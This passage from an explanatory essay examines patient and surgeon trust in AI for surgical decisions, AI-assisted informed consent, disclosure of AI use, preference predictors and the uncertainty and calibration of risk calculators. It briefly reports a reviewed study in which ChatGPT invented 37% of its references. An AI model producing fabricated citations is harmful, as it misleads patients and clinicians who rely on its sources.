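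This was partly because a doctor can answer for a mistake. The men also found a doctor's error easier to forgive, and they valued having someone explain the result. One man, Johan, worried about "a residual factor we have failed to consider", something important that is hard to put into numbers. The men would let AI work unsupervised for a broken bone, where they thought a mistake would matter less.

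Johan's worry also appears in earlier experiments described in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023). Patients were less willing to book a diagnosis by a robot, and would pay significantly more for a human, because they thought a machine was less able to consider what was unusual about them. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's general tendency to reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. This aversion is sometimes reasonable. If the calculator in Ellen's case leaves out frailty, she is right to want a person to look at her.

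The Norwegian men wanted a doctor who takes the AI seriously but can overrule it. One of them, Alexander, said his trust in the healthcare system would suffer if a doctor dismissed the AI's warning and the cancer then grew for a year. Patients are no worse off if doctors overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but doctors who often overrule it when it is right will miss cancers. It is not clear from the interviews how many missed cancers the men would tolerate in exchange for having a doctor decide.

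Other men with prostate cancer have answered differently. Berger and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of patients would accept an AI that decided alone, provided it had proved better than radiologists. Those patients also preferred to have a radiologist involved, so the two groups' views may be closer than they seem, since people can accept an arrangement they would not choose. The 18 interviews also cannot show how common a view is, and they included nobody who had refused AI, because all 18 men had agreed to its use in their own diagnosis.

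Choosing between treating prostate cancer and watching it is more like Ellen's decision than reading a scan is, because it also depends on the patient's preferences. Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, surveyed 110 men on active surveillance, which means regular tests for a slow-growing cancer instead of immediate treatment. The men imagined that a doctor had found them suitable for either course and that an AI then recommended one. If the AI recommended treatment, five men would reject the advice outright and none would follow it without checking. Three would follow it without checking if it recommended surveillance. Most would consider the advice, then ask a doctor or do their own research.

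That caution seems reasonable, since a man can stop surveillance later but cannot undo an operation. The men also held AI to a higher standard than doctors. Proof that AI was more accurate than doctors would increase the trust of 55.5% of them, but proof of equal accuracy would do so for only 31.8%. Chai's team recruited mainly through a newsletter for such patients, and only about 5.5% of subscribers answered, so the sample probably leans towards men who like to study their options.

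Patients' concerns go well beyond accuracy and the final say. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, combined 25 interview and focus-group studies with 528 participants. They sorted the concerns into six themes:

- privacy and the security of health data
- unreliable or unexplained results
- less contact with doctors, and less empathy
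- unclear responsibility when something goes wrong
- bias and unequal access
- the replacement of healthcare workers

A synthesis like this is good evidence that patients have these worries but a poor guide to how common they are, because the original researchers recruited small groups to talk with. Most of the studies came from developed regions. Hou and colleagues argue that many of the worries rest on facts rather than misunderstandings. If so, hospitals will not remove these worries by explaining AI better.

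Urgency can change which worries matter. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) summarises two workshops that Duong and colleagues held with 34 adults in Queensland, Australia. In a scenario about long-term care, average trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 7 when participants knew less about how the AI and their data would be used and which organisations were involved. In short-term care, similar vagueness went with a rise in perceived benefit, from 5.2 to 6.0. Urgency is a better explanation for that rise than vagueness, because participants said that fast, possibly lifesaving care mattered more than data or relationships when someone was acutely ill. With only 34 people, the changes could also be due to chance. Participants saw AI as one more input to a clinician's judgement.

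There is less evidence about surgery itself. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for an experiment on facial surgery, reviews earlier surveys and reports that trust in AI is lowest for surgical uses. People who say they distrust AI in surgery may be picturing a robot performing the operation, and surgical patients may still welcome AI's help with decisions. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes interviews that Gould and colleagues held with 20 knee-replacement patients about using AI to estimate their risks. These patients hoped that personal risk estimates would give them more say, and wanted AI and clinicians to work as partners.

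### What surgeons ask for

Surgeons share some of these demands, but they also worry about losing their own skills. In *German surgeons' perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Henn, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 263 members of a German surgical society in late 2023. Nearly all of them considered safety (95%), usability (96%) and scientific evidence (94%) important before AI entered clinical decisions. Cost mattered to 43%. The answers about concerns are more informative, because a surgeon would be unlikely to call safety unimportant. The most common concern by far was deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through regular use of AI, which worried 81%. Only 25% worried about their jobs and 16% about data privacy. Nineteen percent wanted no AI in decisions at all.

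Many of the questions concerned sudden severe abdominal pain, where a surgeon may have to decide within hours whether to operate. About 60% of the surgeons thought AI could help decide which of these patients were most urgent, but only 45% thought it could make the right diagnosis and 40% thought it could predict deaths. A quarter thought it could prevent unnecessary treatment. Henn and colleagues think the surgeons were too doubtful about predicting deaths, and cite a model for emergency surgery with an AUC of 0.92. But the surgeons could accept that figure and still doubt that the model would change their decisions.

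More than nine in ten of them also said that decisions about abdominal pain currently depend on individual experience. By asking for scientific evidence on AI, they may be holding it to a higher standard than their own practice. This is partly justified because a flawed program can repeat one error in thousands of patients, while a surgeon's errors affect only that surgeon's patients. But a hospital that demands perfect evidence for the program and none for the habits it would replace could keep those habits even if the program is better.

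British and Irish bowel surgeons were more optimistic about results. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of members of the two countries' colorectal association, with 122 complete responses from early 2025. Of these respondents, 76.2% agreed that AI would improve patient outcomes, and the same proportion were concerned about liability if something went wrong. Many expected AI to be held back by a lack of regulatory guidance (86.1%), distrust among surgeons (72.1%) and distrust among patients (66.4%). The last two figures are again guesses about other people, and Gallup's result suggests the guess about patients may be too pessimistic. The surgeons trusted AI more with administrative work than with clinical decisions. They expected the most benefit from help with documentation and imaging, and less from advice during an operation.

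US doctors use AI in the same order. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports an AMA survey in which 81% of physicians used AI, about twice the share in 2023, to keep up with medical research and to help with records. A doctor can correct a bad summary before it harms anyone, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of whether doctors would let AI influence a decision to operate.

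### Do people act on what they say?

In the Ohio State poll, only 42% of respondents were open to AI in their care, yet 51% had used AI to make an important decision about their health without consulting a professional. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 9% had used AI this way even though they were not open to it in their care.

Control probably explains part of this. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight has chosen to ask, can rephrase the question and can ignore the answer. When a hospital runs AI on the same person's scan, the hospital makes those choices. The alternatives also differ, because a hospital patient who turns down AI expects a doctor to take over, while a person at home may have nobody else to ask. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health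 information quickly and 22% to get it at little or no cost.

The 51% is probably too high as a measure of serious decisions, because the Ohio State poll let people decide what counted as "important", and for some that may have been whether to take a painkiller. In the Pew survey, 25% of adults used chatbots to find out what was causing their symptoms and 22% to learn about treatments. The questionnaire shows that 29% of chatbot users, or about one adult in seven, had asked for help deciding whether to see a professional (Pew Research Center, 2026). A survey of more than 5,500 adults also found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice, and that more than half of recent users did so before or after seeing a doctor (West Health, 2026).

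Even so, people use AI that they do not fully trust. In that survey, which West Health conducted with Gallup, only 4% of respondents said they strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. Among recent users, 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Polls about trust are therefore a poor guide to whether people will use AI for everyday questions.

The evidence on serious illness is mixed. Hellmich (2025) reports that, in the survey of 43 countries, patients in worse self-rated health were more likely to reject AI. They may have had more to lose, or more experience of what a good doctor notices. The Queensland workshops suggest that people in immediate danger would care less about how the AI works. Both could be right, since a person with a chronic illness has time to object, unlike someone with a ruptured artery. But the Queensland participants were imagining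 the emergency, and the surveyed hospital patients were answering a questionnaire rather than choosing their care.

A better test would ask patients to give something up to see a clinician. In the rash experiment every visit cost the same, so choosing a clinician cost nothing extra. In real care, patients often have to wait longer to see one. Suppose Ellen could have an AI's assessment of her scan today or a specialist's in six weeks, with some risk of dying while she waited. Her choice would show how much she valued the specialist's judgement, which a question about comfort cannot show. Bracic and colleagues warn that patients' strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places that have too few of them. We can't tell from a survey of people with a free choice whether patients in those places would keep that preference if it meant going without care.

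Ordinary hospital practice does not test this either, because patients seldom learn which software influenced their care and cannot refuse a system they do not know about. When they do know, their doctor's opinion may matter more than their own view of AI. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, people were substantially more likely to choose AI if a primary care clinician nudged them towards it. Ottar, one of the Norwegian men, said that trust in the technology "really comes down to trust in the person". If Ellen is like him, she will accept the calculator when her surgeon recommends it, and her acceptance will be only as well founded as that recommendation.

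## Does it matter whether a person or a machine explains the decision and asks for consent?

Before the operation, Ellen's surgeon sits down with her and tells her what could go wrong, which may calm her. If he asks good questions, he learns about the grandchild. He also promises to do his best for her, and she can hold him to that.

Software can already explain and reassure, and researchers have tested how well it does both. It can also ask Ellen what she wants, but her answer helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. The commitment is harder to hand over to software, even if its wording improves, because the commitment means that a particular person has to answer to her afterwards.

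### How well software informs a patient

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, most of which only graded AI-written texts. Five tested AI in the consent process itself, with good results. Patients who went through AI-assisted consent understood the risks of their procedure better than patients whose physician led the discussion. Before vasectomies, clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 on average with AI assistance and 6.7 without it, and consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6. Patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious after AI-assisted consent, scoring 10.48 against 12.75 on a standard questionnaire.

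The randomised trials among these studies could not hide the use of AI from patients or staff, and a clinician who expects a chatbot to help may give generous ratings to patients who used it. The vasectomy patients still had a consultation, so that result applies to AI used alongside a clinician.

The AI was probably also being compared with hurried doctors. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), an experiment on AI in surgical consent, cites a survey of 550 UK surgeons in which nearly half finished the consent discussion in ten minutes or less. Surgical teams often hold the discussion on the morning of the operation, and fewer than half of patients read the form. A chatbot that Ellen can question for two weeks could improve on that even if it isn't especially good.

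In the studies that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, language models mostly wrote above the recommended eighth-grade reading level, and in one study ChatGPT invented 37% of its references. Those models are old now, and the reading level was easy to lower even then. When researchers asked ChatGPT to simplify its answers, the level fell from twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth.

### One consent conversation under three names

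A patient can understand everything she is told and still feel that nobody properly asked for her consent. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* tested this with 376 UK adults, about 62% of whom had consented to surgery before. They all read about Robin, who needs a diseased gallbladder removed, and then read the same transcript of Robin's consent conversation, written by GPT-4. The researchers told one group that the conversation was with the treating surgeon, another that it was with a junior doctor, and the third that it was with an app called Consent-GPT. In every version, Robin signed a form and the surgeon checked the paperwork.

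Participants then imagined that the surgeon operated carefully but Robin still suffered a known complication. They rated how justified Robin would be in suing the hospital, both if the conversation had mentioned the complication and if it had not.

| | Treating surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Would feel satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
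| Support for suing if Robin had been warned (median, 0–100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing if Robin had not been warned (median, 0–100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

The AI label lowered judgements of validity by about ten percentage points and satisfaction by more than thirty. Many people evidently thought that Robin had given real permission through a process they would have disliked. That distinction is sensible, and it means that a hospital cannot treat valid consent as proof that it has looked after the patient, and a critic cannot infer from patients' dislike of the app that their consent would be defective.

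On suing, the content of the conversation mattered far more than who held it. Failing to mention the complication raised median support by about 60 points in all three groups, while the AI label added 6 to 10 points compared with the surgeon. People seem to hold the app and the doctors to much the same standard of disclosure. (What courts would do is a separate matter.)

The table doesn't show how much of the dissatisfaction is due to the machine. The doctors met Robin in person for ten minutes on the morning of surgery, whereas the app was available online for two weeks beforehand. The researchers chose these details for realism, but people who disliked the app may have been objecting to the screen rather than to the machine. One participant said that a live doctor "might have read body cues and signs" and drawn out more questions. A surgeon on a video call would also have missed some of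 those cues, so adding that version would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The junior doctor scored nearly as well as the surgeon, which also rules out the explanation that people mainly wanted the surgeon who would operate. A stand-in is acceptable, at least when the stand-in is a colleague who can pass concerns back to the surgeon.

Because everyone read the same transcript, the experiment didn't test whether patients learn more from a person or an app, or which is better at finding out what they want. Unlike Robin, who had already decided to have the operation, Ellen is still deciding. An app that explained her valve perfectly but never asked about the next two months would miss something that might change her decision. But an app might also do better than the surgeon, because she could return to it at midnight when she thinks of the birth. In the experiment, the app filed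 its transcript in Robin's medical record, so the surgeon would know about such concerns if he read it.

### What the words do and what the label does

Many studies have found that people rate AI's written replies as kinder than doctors'. In the best-known one, Ayers and colleagues took patients' questions from an online forum and had clinicians grade answers from ChatGPT and physicians without knowing who wrote them. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

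Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 of those questions to separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who participants were told wrote it. Each of 1,454 US adults imagined being the patient and read one reply, written by either a physician or ChatGPT. The researchers told them it came from a physician or from a chatbot, regardless of which had actually written it. The table gives the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

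| | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Written by a physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People rated replies written by ChatGPT about one point higher than replies written by physicians, whichever label the replies carried. Labelling a reply as a physician's raised its rating by 0.25 to 0.35 points. The wording therefore mattered roughly three to four times as much as the label, and correctly labelled ChatGPT replies still rated higher than correctly labelled physician replies. The label mattered relatively more when people rated how far they trusted the reply, with ChatGPT's wording adding 0.82 points and the physician label 0.36.

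The effect of the wording includes the effect of how much time went into writing it. The physicians were answering strangers on Reddit, and trained coders rated their replies as much more hurried than the chatbot's (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale), with less reassurance and less acknowledgement of the patient's feelings. A surgeon with half an hour to write might well close the gap, but few surgeons have that long. The estimated effect of the label may also be slightly off. Ruben and colleagues dropped people who misremembered the stated author, and the groups told "chatbot" ended up about half the size of the others. If many of the people dropped had missed or disbelieved the label, those who remained may have been unusually alert to it.

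In other experiments, too, believing that a reply came from AI modestly lowered people's ratings of it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which 6,282 participants found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Those studies concerned emotional support in general rather than medical care. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), researchers gave 1,050 people the same medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". The human label raised ratings of empathy and reliability by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58 times in 100, against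 50 if labels made no difference. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

The "AI" label lowered scores and, surprisingly, "human + AI" scored no better, perhaps because people could not tell what the doctor had done.

A doctor who carefully revises an AI draft may improve it, however. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations for families of intensive care patients nearing the end of life. Healthcare professionals gave high marks for empathy to about 85% of AI drafts that a physician had revised, but to only 43% of explanations by physicians alone and 42% of those by AI alone. The panel was small, with thirty professionals from one hospital, and did not include the families. Still, AI alone did not show its usual advantage in empathy in these end-of-life explanations.

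### Why the label is more than a prejudice

The label effect gives hospitals an incentive to hide AI authorship. The highest rating in Ruben's table went to replies that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers credited to a physician, so a hospital that cared only about satisfaction scores would mislabel its replies in the same way. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found the same incentive in a survey of 1,455 people, who preferred AI-drafted replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale but were less satisfied when told that AI was the author. More than three quarters were satisfied whoever the author was, so a hospital would have lost little satisfaction by being honest.

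A signature implies a factual claim, which can be true or false. If Ellen reads "I've looked at your scan and I'm not worried", signed by her surgeon, she assumes that he looked and that she can come back to him if he is wrong. The signature is honest if he has read an AI's draft, corrected it and means to stand by it. If nobody has read the draft, the sentence is just as soothing, but she has no such assurance. A patient who rates the unsigned version lower may simply be noticing that this assurance is missing.

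*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) offers some support for this. Participants chose the source of each reply instead of being assigned one. They imagined a painful event, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died, and picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", knowing that the labels were accurate. They mostly picked the human deck, but when they picked the AI deck, they rated the replies as better and said they felt more heard.

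People apparently want something from a human reply that ratings of its quality don't measure. They may have valued knowing that a person had thought about them at all. They can't have been responding to a relationship, because the people who wrote the replies were strangers, and in the first studies were undergraduate research assistants. As in the rash experiment, though, participants gave up nothing by choosing a human.

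*Large language models for surgical informed consent* raises the concern that simulated empathy could affect a patient's autonomy. A frightened patient may agree to an operation because she feels understood, whether by a person or a machine. Surgeons can also charm patients into operations, but an app used across a hospital system would influence every patient in the same way, and its owner can adjust that influence.

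### Consulting an AI in front of the patient

In most consultations, the doctor talks to the patient and the AI's output appears only on the doctor's screen. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) studied how patients' trust changes when they know about the AI. In two experiments, adults in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, such as an emergency or a glaucoma follow-up. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the images of the retina, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis.

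In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions fell when the AI suggested a diagnosis but not when it used highlighting. Trust averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Chance could explain the difference between highlighting and no AI. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, people also saw the doctor as less trustworthy and less attentive to what was particular about them. Many wrote that they feared a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some proposed that the doctor state a diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

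The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis. Trust was about half a point higher when the doctor reached a judgement first (5.35) than when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together (4.87). Trust was 5.17 when the doctor used no AI, so using one caused no measurable loss of trust if the doctor judged first.

This label effect is more reasonable. A doctor used AI in both versions, and people responded to information about how much the AI could have influenced the result. This response may explain why people in the earlier experiment gave no credit for the vaguer label "human + AI".

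The type of AI affected people's trust more than their intention to follow the doctor's advice. It made no reliable difference to that intention in the first experiment and only a modest one in the second. All the visits ended with a worrying result, and people may accept treatment when an eye is at risk even if they dislike how the doctor found the problem. The participants were 25 on average, far younger than most people with glaucoma, and they never learned whether the AI had agreed with the doctor.

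Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found that it also matters who starts the consultation with the AI. Their 166 participants watched a technician scan a patient's leg for a blood clot. They rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help. The two studies are consistent if patients like an AI that checks a professional's work but are warier of one the professional seems to need. However, a technician's mistake lowered participants' opinion of the technician when the AI had corrected it.

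Ellen's surgeon could already follow this advice by telling her his own assessment of her heart, then showing her the calculator's 10% figure and saying whether it changed his mind. This would take him longer, and hospitals buy such software partly to save time. It might also be only for show if he abandoned his own view whenever the calculator gave a different answer. Patients would find that hard to detect, because they can't see how firmly he holds his opinion, only that he gave it first.

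### When must the patient be told?

Consent is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and communicates the choice. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* assumes that a clinician remains responsible for judging whether the patient is capable and choosing freely, even if an app does much of the explaining. It also notes that, on many philosophical accounts, an AI cannot itself "take" consent because it cannot bear moral responsibility.

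The hard part for AI is deciding what counts as relevant. UK law once left this to the medical profession. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), UK doctors have had to find out which risks are material to each patient, given their circumstances and values. A 10% chance of dying within a month is material to nearly anyone, and the early timing of the deaths is especially material to Ellen because of the birth.

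By the same reasoning, the use of AI is material when knowing about it could reasonably affect the patient's decision. Software that types up the surgeon's notes doesn't meet that test, though she may have views about her privacy. But if she is frail and the surgeon is relying on a risk calculator that ignores frailty, his use of it is material. She most needs to hear that the true risk may be higher than the calculator's 10%, since hearing only that the team uses AI would tell her almost nothing.

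In Park's *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI* (2024), a survey experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea, respondents considered information about a diagnostic AI at least about as important as the short-term effects that doctors already disclose. This comparison with a routine disclosure is more convincing than if respondents had only said that the information matters.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), advises surgeons to explain to patients in plain terms what the AI does, and whether it helps with diagnosis, guides the operation or carries out part of it. Surgeons should say how they will check and override the AI and how much experience they have with it. Depending on the system, they should probably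 also cover bias, malfunction and the security of the patient's data. They should be ready to discuss how care would differ without the AI. That discussion could become awkward if operating with AI becomes safer and more common, because a patient who declines it will then need to know that she is choosing the riskier option.

Doctors may not be able to explain all this. Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026), in *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, point out that clinicians often don't fully understand how the algorithms reach their recommendations. In *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues, 2025), ten colorectal cancer doctors said they found AI-based advice hard to communicate. But Ellen mainly needs to know what the software contributed to the advice, how well it works for people like her,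 and what happens if it is wrong. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm works, just as she doesn't need to know the chemistry of her anaesthetic.

A more practical objection is that a large hospital may run dozens of AI tools. Spending one minute on each of ten would take up the whole consent discussion that nearly half of the UK surgeons reported, leaving no time to discuss the operation. Adding the notices to the consent form would save time, but most patients already don't read the form. Some scholars warn of "consent desensitization", in which people who face too many requests stop making real choices. A patient who has initialled many notices about software may miss the one about a score used in deciding her treatment.

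The best reply is to disclose more the more a tool influences the decision. Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification*, propose something close to this. They sort uses of AI into those that need no notice, only a notice, or formal consent. The criteria are how autonomously the model works, whether it departs from standard practice, whether it deals with patients directly, how much clinical risk it adds, and the administrative burden. In Ellen's case, the note-taking software might appear on a public list, and the calculator would be explained in a sentence or two during the conversation. A program that adjusted her drugs during the operation without anyone's approval would need her specific agreement.

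This has two difficulties. A hospital has an incentive to class its tools as minor, and a tool's influence on decisions changes as surgeons use it. Surgeons who treat a score as a curiosity in January may be using it to settle cases by June, even if the software hasn't changed, so somebody would have to keep checking how much it influences their decisions.

The other difficulty is that consent covers only what doctors propose to do. If the hospital's 8% cut-off keeps Ellen from ever meeting a surgeon, nobody asks her permission for anything, even though this is the AI with the most influence over her life. She needs to be told that a score ruled her out, and she needs a person she can ask to review the decision.

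Hospitals have no settled practice for telling patients about AI. In September 2026 a health information chief from the Mass General Brigham hospital group, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist from the US research agency ARPA-H were still debating the question Bruce (2026) poses in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*. In *The OR black box in urology*, a survey of 316 patients at a university hospital, 96.2% consented to video recording of their operations, and patients ranked being asked among their most important conditions. This suggests that few would refuse if asked, at least when the risk is low, though agreeing to a camera is easier than agreeing to a machine's advice.

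### Patients who cannot answer

Suppose Ellen survives the operation but has a stroke and cannot say whether she wants to stay on a ventilator. Doctors would usually ask her daughter what Ellen would have chosen. Relatives are not very good at predicting this. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled earlier studies and found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time.

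Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model, the "patient preference predictor", might help. It would use Ellen's age and other characteristics, along with surveys of what people say they would want, to estimate what she would want. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing and past decisions. Supporters hope for better predictions and a lighter burden on families, who may live with the decision for years.

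The predictions would be hard to check, because the patient can't say what she wants. Researchers can compare them with what healthy people say about an imagined stroke, but people who fall ill often adapt to conditions they had dreaded. The personalised version has further problems. Ellen wrote her emails for other readers and in other moods, and she may never have agreed to let a hospital mine them.

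Another objection is that the survey-based version treats Ellen as a member of a group rather than as an individual. If 70% of women like her would refuse long-term ventilation, a rule that follows the majority would be right for 70 in 100 and wrong for the other 30. Even for the 70, it would not take their reasons into account. Igoumenidis and Velonaki warn more generally of "machine paternalism", in which an AI follows its programmers' values instead of the patient's.

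These objections are stronger against letting the model decide than against using its estimate as a starting point. Suppose 30% of women like Ellen would want ventilation, so the odds are 30 to 70. Her daughter then recalls her saying, "Whatever happens, keep me going until the baby comes." If women who want ventilation are four times as likely to say such a thing as women who don't, the odds become 120 to 70, or about 63% in favour. That remark reverses the prediction, and only someone who knew Ellen could have supplied it. But a tired daughter who sees "70% would refuse" on a screen may keep the remark to herself.

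Some patients also care more about having their family decide than about whether the prediction is accurate. A mother may trust her daughter to weigh things the mother never foresaw, or she may want to spare her daughter the choice. When Ellen's surgeon asks her before the operation what she would want if things went badly, he can also ask whether she would want her family to decide and whether they should consider a computer's guess at all.

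## Can an AI say how sure it is, and does that help?

Ellen may ask how certain the calculator's 10% figure is when her surgeon shows it to her. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) quotes someone whose family was told by a cancer consultant that the patient had a 70% chance of survival. This person later wondered how reliable the figure was, and thought that knowing the range around it might have changed the treatment.

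### Why one patient's risk is uncertain

Part of the doubt is chance, which would remain even if the calculator were perfect.

The calculator itself adds further uncertainty. Its developers used data from a limited number of patients and chose one statistical method out of many, and other patients or another method would have given Ellen a different figure. The calculator may also be less accurate for her if she is unlike the patients in its data or if her hospital measures valves differently.

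Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much one patient's estimate depends on such things. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was cancer, and applied them all to the same 100 women. The models ranked patients well, with an average AUC above 0.9. When only the sample of training patients varied, and each sample had 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 4 percentage points on average. When the statistical method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital varied too, the estimates spanned 39 points on average, and 99 points for one woman. With surgery recommended at a risk of 10% or more, about one model in nine disagreed with the majority about a typical woman. That share was almost as high with 10,000 training patients as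 with 400. (The larger training sets were synthetic, built to resemble real patients.)

Calculators that display a range usually show only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. For one invented patient, a head-injury calculator called CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. If other sources of uncertainty matter for head injuries as they do for ovarian tumours, the full range is much wider.

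Barreñada and colleagues do not want hospitals to abandon these models, because a model can improve decisions across a thousand patients even if an equally good one would have led to different treatment for some of them. They also point out that Ellen has no single true risk for the models to estimate. She belongs to many groups, and adding frailty to the calculator would move her into one with a different death rate.

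### Calibration and the point at which to treat

A hospital can't check Ellen's 10%, but it can check the calculator's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called this the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure of performance. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, since a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

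Bad calibration does its harm at the point where a probability turns into a decision. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out where that point lies in the 1970s, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the argument. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*, and no further test is available. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treatment gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worth giving when

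*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If an operation does four units of good to a patient with the disease and one unit of harm to a patient without it, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. (The formula for net benefit given earlier weights false alarms by *t* / (1 − *t*). At a threshold of 20% that weight is one quarter, which is *H* divided by *B*.)

Now suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 25%. All of them are above the threshold, so the surgeons operate on all of them. What the patients gain depends on how many really have the disease:

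25 have it: 25 × 4 − 75 × 1 = a gain of 25 units
15 have it: 15 × 4 − 85 × 1 = a loss of 25 units

In the second case, the patients would have done better if the hospital had operated on nobody instead of using the model. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues note in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that researchers have called miscalibration "clinically harmful" when it makes a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. They think this definition is too narrow, because a model can beat both policies and still do much worse than it would after recalibration. The AUC would not reveal the miscalibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk.

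### The values inside a cut-off

A surgeon can learn from data how often an operation causes a complication, but not how bad the complication is compared with an untreated disease. In the example, someone decided that missing the benefit was four times as bad as suffering the harm. A patient who dreads the harm twice as much has an *H* of 2 and a threshold of 33%, and should refuse the operation when the estimated probability is 25%, even if that estimate is perfectly accurate. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Software that displays "operate" above 20% applies the four-to-one ratio to everybody without showing it to the patient or the surgeon.

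Thresholds also differ widely between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lump in the lung.

Surgeons' values may also influence the probabilities they give. In *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, shoulder surgeons judged identical written cases. Those who would operate typically estimated a 70% to 79% chance of benefit, compared with 15% to 29% among those who would not. Their estimates of harm differed much less. The surgeons may have read the evidence differently and decided accordingly, or they may have decided first and let the decision shape their estimates. A risk calculator can also be used to support a decision already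 made. One surgeon interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* said that a colleague who wanted to "stack the deck against surgery" could use one. A percentage given alone is more useful for this than one with a wide range around it.

### When knowing the range changes the decision

The range often makes no difference to what the surgeon should do. Suppose half of the 100 patients have a 5% probability of disease and half have 45%, but nobody can tell which is which. The average is still 25%, and operating on all of them still gains 25 units. A surgeon who has to decide now and can learn nothing more should therefore do the same as if every patient's probability were exactly 25%.

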